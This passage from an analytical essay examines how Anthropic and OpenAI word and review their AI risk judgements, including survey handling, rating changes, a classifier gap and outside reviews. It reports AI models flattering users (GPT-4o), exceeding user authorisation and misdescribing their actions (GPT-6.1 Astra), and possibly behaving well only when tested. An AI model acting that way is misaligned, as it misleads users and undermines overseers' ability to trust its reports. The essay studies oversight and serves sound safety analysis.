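At least 200 employees see the final report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance see a version with very few redactions. Until July, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to the full text. Anthropic expects these readers to object if the public version is misleading. This check is useful, but a large audience does not guarantee that anyone will object, as the teleconference before the Challenger launch showed. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, but an employee who thinks a likelihood is too low is not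 reporting a breach.

Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic concludes that a model does not cross the threshold, it therefore also removes the main requirement for an outsider to check its work. The public version of the report omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions themselves. The Trust can still demand a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, but they get the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so the chief executive will often have decided before they finish. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, reviewed part of the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

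The meaning of a rule-out also depends on how the company defines the threshold. Under the July definition, Anthropic's models cross the AI research threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the change. If AI tools doubled what researchers achieve while a chip shortage halved it, progress would continue at its old speed and the second test would not be met. Anthropic defends this by arguing that the two effects could keep offsetting each other. A director who reads only "below the threshold" would miss how it is defined, just as readers of the 2007 estimate on Iran could miss the footnote defining a nuclear weapons programme.

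### Words that support other words

Reports under the policy should be "direct, candid, and informative", but the policy has no rule on how to express likelihood or analytic confidence. Headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". One heading states that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

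Four narrower claims support this one. Two are that such misalignment is "unlikely", based on experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. The other two are that it is "somewhat unlikely", based on what Anthropic knows about training. All four are weaker than the claim they support, but together they can justify it if the four lines of evidence are independent.

For example, any one of the four lines of evidence, taken alone, might lower an even chance to 20 percent ("unlikely") or 30 percent ("somewhat unlikely"). If all four are independent, together they lower it to about 1 percent. If they share a weakness, such as models that recognise tests and behave well in them, the chance could be close to 20 percent. The report lists this weakness among its limitations, under a heading about the possibility that awareness of testing is more common than Anthropic believes. Readers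 of the summary need to know how much the four lines overlap, as well as the likelihood word at the top.

Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes that review. The review may catch errors, but it isn't independent evidence about whether Anthropic's models are trustworthy.

Anthropic has sometimes been frank about its confidence. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Such a caveat gives a board more information than a bare rule-out, but the policy does not require one.

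### OpenAI's reviews

OpenAI's rules are spread over several documents. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject this advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

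In November OpenAI described a process with three stages: research, use by employees, and release. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) leaves the Safety Advisory Group's role in this process unclear, since the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, is more specific about what staff must write down. They estimate the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. Their approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory. They also record why the remaining risk is acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail.

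This last requirement comes close to the "responsiveness" that Friedman and Zeckhauser wanted analysts to report. A justification might say, for instance, that the risk is acceptable unless somebody finds a reliable way around the filter on biological questions. Executives would then know which news should make them reconsider. The justification would be more useful if it also gave the probability that such news will arrive in the next few months.

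OpenAI also recognises that testers may fail to get a model to show everything it can do, so it treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's abilities. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves unclear how likely the staff think it is that the model has crossed the threshold. They might put the probability at 95 percent, or at only 15 percent but consider that too high to risk. A board deciding how much to spend on safeguards should know which. OpenAI does at least disclose the practice, whereas CIA analysts did not tell readers that they had built similar caution into their estimate of Iraq's weapons.

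OpenAI has begun to ask for arguments before training as well. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

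Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the documents, and any one of them can veto the training run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the managers in charge of a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This could reward careful work, but it could also reward a persuasive case if the people giving the performance reviews want the run to go ahead. Prendergast described this incentive in his theory of yes men.

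The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines include dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. Like devil's advocacy, this is criticism on request, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that it will change fewer minds than a sincere objection. A veto matters more because a reviewer who has one does not need to change anybody's mind.

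OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November to assess parts of its safety work from inside. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. If an employee has a doubt, the public might therefore learn only that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, pointed out in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages.

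### Shared stakes

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one needs a safety case before public launch, and a governance body within the company decides whether the case is adequate. The company also applies this approach to large-scale internal use of models that reach its levels for AI research.

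The table compares the two routes for which the developers give more detail.

| | Anthropic's risk reports | OpenAI's release decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| Where the evidence is condensed | The report's executive summary | The group's recommendation; the published model report |
| Must the authors state confidence? | No | They estimate probability and severity; the Frontier Governance Framework has no separate rule on confidence |
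| Does dissent travel? | Internal comments go to the deciders, then to the board and Trust | The Frontier Governance Framework has no rule on this |
| Do authors and deciders share a stake in release? | Yes | Yes |

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a message loses detail when the sender and the reader want different things. Specialists who want roughly what their chief executive wants can therefore report to that executive quite precisely. The model predicts that more detail is lost when the company reports to regulators, outside trustees and the public, whose interests differ more from its own. But the model also assumes that the analyst sees the threat accurately, and sharing the company's interests may distort the analyst's judgement. Specialists whose employer needs a release may come to believe that the AI model is safe, just as debaters came to believe the side that organisers had assigned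 to them.

### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Qualifiers are most easily lost in summaries, and the law sets no scale for likelihood or confidence.

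Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk. They can use a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, in figures or in words. One company could report "moderate", another "unlikely, high impact", and a third ranges of percentages and euros. A regulator could not easily tell which company was reporting the greatest risk.

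A matrix can also put very different risks in the same box. If "unlikely" covers 5 to 20 percent and "high impact" covers 100 to 1,000 deaths, a 6 percent chance of 100 deaths shares a box with a 19 percent chance of 900 deaths, though the expected deaths are 6 and 171. A probability distribution avoids this problem but does not show whether it came from years of data or one afternoon's discussion.

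Developers even define "catastrophic" differently. OpenAI calls a risk catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, in line with California's SB 53. Anthropic uses the word in its policy for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and covers the legal definition in separate documents. So the same model could have a very low catastrophic risk under Anthropic's policy but not under SB 53.

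### How confident a safety case can be

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method for building and testing safety cases. They found confidence difficult to quantify, though trying to do so could improve the argument.

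Part of the difficulty is that small doubts add up, as with the three inferences about bin Laden. Authors who are 95 percent sure of each of ten independent claims should be only about 60 percent sure that all ten are true. An executive who sees ten claims marked "95 percent" may well expect the combined figure to be much higher.

To make the estimates for individual claims easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues had language models carry out a Delphi exercise, in which panel members give estimates, see each other's reasons and revise. Anyone can inspect the record and repeat the exercise. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement could be little stronger as evidence than one model's estimate. Barrett and colleagues also proposed a way for developers to decide which "defeaters", or possible reasons an argument could fail, to investigate first.

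For very rare disasters, confidence cannot stay in a separate sentence from likelihood. Suppose a safety case, if sound, puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, and its authors are 99 percent sure that it is sound. If it is unsound, the chance might be 1 in 100. Then

overall risk = 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

which is 1 in 10,000, or a hundred times the figure in the safety case. With 90 percent confidence it would be 1 in 1,000. Almost all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. A director who reads "one in a million, high confidence" as two pieces of good news has misunderstood the position, and the authors should work out the combined figure for them.

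Nobody has a good way to estimate how dangerous a model would be if the argument for its safety failed. The Reactor Safety Study at least drew on records of how often pumps and valves broke, and its error margins were still far too small. Developers also can't check their calibration against catastrophes that haven't happened. They could record probabilities for near-term events, such as whether outsiders will break a safeguard within three months, and score those forecasts later. Anthropic already has to review some of its past decisions in each risk report, but its policy doesn't require it to have attached probabilities to them.

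It is also hard to know whether the person who approves a report has understood it. Kent learned only by chance how the State Department had read "serious possibility". Before the decision, a company could ask its chief executive to write down how likely serious harm is, how well founded that estimate is and what evidence would change it. It could then compare those answers with the answers of the people who wrote the report. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires such a check.

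## AI developers: what reviews, incidents and staff accounts show

Anthropic publishes its risk reports, and outsiders have seen some of the evidence behind them. One judgement can therefore be traced from the employees who made it to the two words that most readers saw.

The judgement concerned Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model in February 2026. A model that could do the work of AI researchers might speed up AI development dangerously, so Anthropic had to decide how close Opus 4.6 came to being able to do that work. In its February report, the company rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low".

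### Sixteen answers

Anthropic's usual tests could no longer settle whether Opus 4.6 could match an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that the model reached or nearly reached the top of the scale on most tasks in one internal suite of research problems. The designer of another suite had judged that a model scoring under 0.6 could not match an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic therefore could not use that suite to rule out that the model was as good as such a researcher, though the score does not prove that it was.

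Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6, with three months of modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company handled the answers.

| Stage | Result or wording |
|---|---|
| First answers | 11 people chose "below 50 percent"; 5 gave other answers |
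| After Anthropic questioned the 5 again | 15 chose "below 50 percent"; 1 never answered directly |
| Risk report, list of evidence | "None of the participants believed" that the model met the threshold |
| Risk report, discussion | The model is "not at (or very close to)" fully automating research, so the risk is "low for the time being" |
| Risk report, overall rating | "Very low" |

The lowest answer on offer was "below 50 percent." If all 16 participants had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have ticked it, and Anthropic could still have written "none of the participants," which sounds like 16 people answering no. METR concluded that the answers to this question alone were compatible with any level of risk between zero and 50 percent. It suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting people write in any figure.

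A "below 50 percent" chance that the model could replace a junior researcher could still be consistent with a "very low" risk of catastrophe, because a model with that ability might still be very unlikely to cause one. If the chance that the model had the ability were 40 percent, and the chance that a catastrophe would follow were 1 in 1,000, the overall risk would be 1 in 2,500. Anthropic did not make that argument. It based the rating on the model's limited abilities, which the survey had not established.

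METR was also unsure that ruling out full automation was enough, because progress might speed up enormously if AI carried out all the experiments while people still chose the direction of the research. The survey gave some reason to take this seriously, as participants estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, or a doubling. METR's own trials had made it sceptical of such self-reports, but that scepticism applies equally to the reassuring answers about replacing a researcher.

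### Asking again

Anthropic went back only to the five people who had first given other answers. In the system card, a document it published with the model, it said that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. This may well be true, but some of the other 11 may also have misread the question. Because Anthropic did not ask them, the procedure could reduce the number of alarming answers but could not increase it.

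METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and found no reason to think they had put strong pressure on anyone. But people may change their answers without strong pressure. In Prendergast's theory of yes men, a hint of what the boss thinks is enough to shift a worker's answer towards it. Asking people a second time already hints that their first answer was a problem.

The questionnaire also contained hints. Its title named the threshold, and its first lines stated that staff answers would be one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold "out or in". The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do, but rated it a minor issue. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies AI risk, was harsher. In a comment reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Opus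 4.6*, he saw clear potential for groupthink and for professional and social pressure. He relied on Anthropic's published account, whereas METR had at least seen the summaries.

A more serious problem was that Anthropic's risk report said "none", counting the participant who never answered directly as a no. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR called this a significant issue in its original review, but removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR also expected Anthropic to restore the word "modest", which was in the survey question but missing from the report's description of it.

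The five original answers were lost in the same way. The system card mentioned them, but the risk report's entry on the survey did not. The report's executive summary left out more. Both it and the discussion described the model as "far" from fully automating research, but only the discussion added that Opus 4.6 might be approaching parity with entry-level researchers on well-defined tasks, and that the remaining gap was getting harder to demonstrate. This is a documented case of uncertainty absorption in which somebody had a fuller text available at each step.

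### Right for other reasons

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the risk report's evidence alone.

Anthropic made its judgement in February, before any of that experience of public use was available. A correct conclusion is therefore weak evidence of good analysis, just as finding bin Laden in Abbottabad did not show which adviser had judged best.

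The review also came too late to affect the decision. Anthropic gave METR non-public material on 6 March, a month after releasing the model. METR sent its list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, delivered both versions on 27 April, and published in May. METR's requests for more participants and neutral wording could improve the next survey, but not the judgement under review.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review. It allowed the review to appear, which counts in its favour, and removed nothing from the text. METR was also free throughout to tell people that it was reviewing the report, so they would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information. Even a veto that companies seldom use changes what readers can infer from the reviews they see. If five of ten reviews were critical and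 companies blocked three of those, only two of the seven published reviews would be critical.

### "Very low" becomes "low"

The August report was 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), so most people will know it through its ratings and the press. The misalignment rating got the most attention. Anthropic called this risk "very low but not negligible" in February and "very low, but higher than for previous models" in an April update, then changed the rating to "low" in August.

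Anthropic said it raised the rating in August because of "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". But it also thought its own arguments "likely still support" the old rating, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports. The rating had stayed the same in April even though the estimated risk had gone up, and it rose in August although the arguments had barely changed.

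Readers could not easily tell these two situations apart because, as thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. As with safety cases, most of a very small risk can come from the chance that the argument is wrong. If confidence in the argument falls from 99 to 90 percent, the overall risk can rise about tenfold, which could turn "very low" into "low" even though the argument has not changed.

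Losing confidence in an argument is a good reason to raise a risk rating, and Anthropic was right to do so if the incidents had made it less confident in its arguments. The incidents were evidence of how far to trust those arguments, although The Next Web describes the change as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence. But the rating now uses one word for both likelihood and analytic confidence. A director who sees only "low" cannot tell whether the danger has grown or the company has become less sure of its reasoning, and these call for different responses.

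thezvi found another reason to doubt that "very low" was ever available. Anthropic confined its analysis to misalignment that arises by accident, on the grounds that the risk of somebody causing it deliberately was "low". But a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. If the deliberate kind is "low", then the risk from both kinds together is at least "low", however good the arguments about accidents are.

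### Less confidence, same finding

In August, Anthropic again found that its models had not reached its threshold for automated research, and it rated the risk "low". The February report had used both "low" and "very low" for the same risk, so the August rating could be read as either unchanged or an increase.

The clearer change was in Anthropic's confidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. This is more useful to a board than the rating because it signals that the next decision to rule out a risk will also rest on weaker evidence.

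Anthropic also had a newer test, CoBench, which measures how often a model finds the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2, an unreleased model that employees use heavily, scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview, from earlier in the year. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. The real difference between the two models may be smaller than their scores suggest, because Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, which lowers that model's score in particular.

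A test cutoff of 85 is useful only if crossing it would change the conclusion. When Opus 4.6 passed a cutoff of 0.6 in February, Anthropic turned to other evidence and still concluded that the model had not reached the capability threshold. That can be reasonable once, but if it happens with every test, it becomes the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA.

Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, which had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the August report accepts that the company's models may give such people significant help, but finds that the models do not meet the new threshold. A reader who saw only that finding and remembered the old wording would wrongly conclude that the report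 had ruled out significant help. The American command in Saigon created the same problem in 1967 when it removed the militia from its count of enemy forces.

The new definition may be better. thezvi thinks substitution for experts is a reasonable main concern, though he worries about considering nothing else. More broadly, he objects that developers adjust a threshold when a model is about to cross it harmlessly, which defeats the purpose of agreeing on it beforehand. He also expects developers to act on a real danger that their thresholds miss.

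Anthropic had weaker evidence when it decided to use Model 2 inside the company than it would have for a public release. Axios reports that Anthropic has no plans to release it and describes it as one of many exploratory models. Anthropic now reviews such models before employees use them widely, and tried Model 2 first in places with better controls. But this review is much shorter than the one before a release and consists mostly of discussions among the people involved. Most of its evidence comes from earlier versions of the model.

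### A gap nobody had counted

The most serious disclosure in August was that Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that block requests for help with biological weapons, had not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The company had assumed they were working, but they were off for this traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the records that reviewers would normally check.

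After finding the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 safety tests. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse, and the company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. That conclusion depends on how rarely Sonnet 5 misses harmful material, because staff could not read all 133 million exchanges.

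Anthropic's February report had not considered the contractors' platforms at all, and in August the company raised its rating of the biological risk as of February from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. That inference is sound, and it applies to every rating in the report. The Reactor Safety Study had a similar weakness in its treatment of fire. In both cases the analysts could have estimated each listed danger correctly and still understated the total risk.

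A second failure on the same platforms came to light in April 2026. A few contractors had obtained access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip rather than through its own reporting chain.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the gap, since the report would have looked more reassuring without it and few outsiders could have known. Even so, The Next Web notes that most coverage led with the misalignment rating and Model 2. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not asked for an outside review of the report.

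### Two releases at OpenAI

Risk reports show how a company words its judgements, but they seldom show what its leaders decide when those judgements are unwelcome. OpenAI has made two such decisions public.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the standard tests had looked good and that a trial with a small number of users suggested they liked the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and called the launch "the wrong call".

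Like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers had a concern they could not quantify. The figures favouring launch were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because people tend to like being flattered and the trial had counted the model's flattery as a success. OpenAI later promised to hold back launches over behaviour such as deception, even when it could not measure the problem well and the other figures were good.

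In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Astra sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

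Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was better at persisting with difficult tasks, and that Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits. The executives therefore had a commercial reason to release the model as well as a reason to hold it back, and their developer conference was a day away.

The testers' warning may have prevailed in 2026 because they had measurements, but too much else had changed to be sure. OpenAI had already been through the GPT-4o episode. Three days before the Astra news, it had disclosed that a different model had reached the internet during training, and it had paused work on its most powerful systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development. By then, a release might have embarrassed the company more than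 a delay.

The Astra case shows that a company can cancel a planned release for safety, but not how often testers' objections succeed. Companies have good reason to announce such cancellations and no reason to disclose that they released a model over an objection. The GPT-4o case is publicly known mainly because users noticed the fault within days.

### What staff report

Some employees have described the process less favourably than their companies do. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). He called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

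This reply doesn't directly address his complaint, since a company can tighten its controls because its culture is poor. Robinson knew how the safety reports were produced, so his view is worth more than an outsider's. But "broken" is a general judgment that doesn't, on its own, identify a removed caveat or a changed estimate. Brian Jones's account of the British dossier on Iraq was more useful to investigators because he named the claims he had questioned.

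In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

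This unease is consistent with Anthropic's "low" rating in August, which covered the models the company had by mid-July, as it was then using them. The employees were talking about the release of stronger models. Directors would still want to know about the unease. "Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. A company could find out how widespread the worry is by asking all employees for a percentage in an anonymous survey.

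One sign of disagreement appeared in an official document. Anthropic had asked Claude to review part of the August report, and The Next Web quotes Claude's statement that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. A reader who knows this can treat the "low" rating as the outcome of a dispute. The American estimate of Iraq's weapons was more informative because it named the dissenting agencies and printed their reasons.

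### Where the older cases fit, and where they don't

These documents record caveats disappearing between one text and the next, a change of definition that made a finding harder to interpret, and testers whose unease was given less weight than a favourable trial. They do not show that commercial interest caused any of this. Cables from Saigon show generals asking for a lower enemy count, but nobody has published a message from an AI executive asking for a lower risk rating. The cables took years to become public, so the lack of such a message is not strong evidence either way.

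The direction of the errors gives a little more evidence. METR objected to the survey's title and opening lines, the label on its main table, the selective follow-up, the missing answer and the missing word "modest". All five would make Opus 4.6 seem less capable or Anthropic's evidence seem stronger. If such errors were equally likely to go either way, five would all go in the same direction in about one survey in 16. But the same team made them all, perhaps with the same expectation, and a reviewer checking a reassuring claim will mostly find flaws that made it too reassuring. People who already believed that the model fell short could have made all five mistakes without considering revenue.

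Risk assessors have had commercial stakes before, as the Challenger commission's findings on Morton Thiokol showed. Anthropic is unusual in also using its risk analysis to make the case for the company. In February it wrote that its continued development of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because this development keeps the company in a position to do good, and it reached the same conclusion in August. thezvi remarks that Anthropic obviously cannot be objective about this. American intelligence analysts, by contrast, are not allowed to argue for a policy in their assessments.

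AI developers publish far more than intelligence agencies do, and sooner. METR found the miscounted answer within about three months, whereas the public waited years for the full text of the Iraq estimate. Anthropic published a correction to its February rating after six months, without an inquiry.

A new AI model can exceed the range of last year's tests, and analysts then know less about it than they knew about its weaker predecessor. Rocket engineers mostly did not have this problem, because an O-ring does not improve between flights and each launch adds to what they know about it. AI analysts then replace measurements with surveys and impressions, which hopes and expectations can influence more easily. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice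 as fast. Doubling is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research, so its judgment that it has not reached the threshold depends on a kind of estimate that METR has found people make badly.

AI models now also do some of the analysis. Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked whether the draft report was faithful to what the company knew. In a review that took 24 minutes, Claude first disclosed that it had a conflict of interest, and it called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful. It also found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had removed an informative incident from the public version instead of summarizing it. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair and said some would have been worth addressing at greater length, but it published the report without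 doing so.

Few human reviewers could search so much material so quickly, and readers could see criticism that the authors had not acted on. But the review was not independent, and the two checks could miss the same problems because another Claude model had searched the contractors' conversations. Experiments have also found that some language models make claims sound more certain when they rewrite them. Nobody has shown that this happened in Anthropic's reports, and an outside reviewer could test for it by comparing each draft with the notes behind it.
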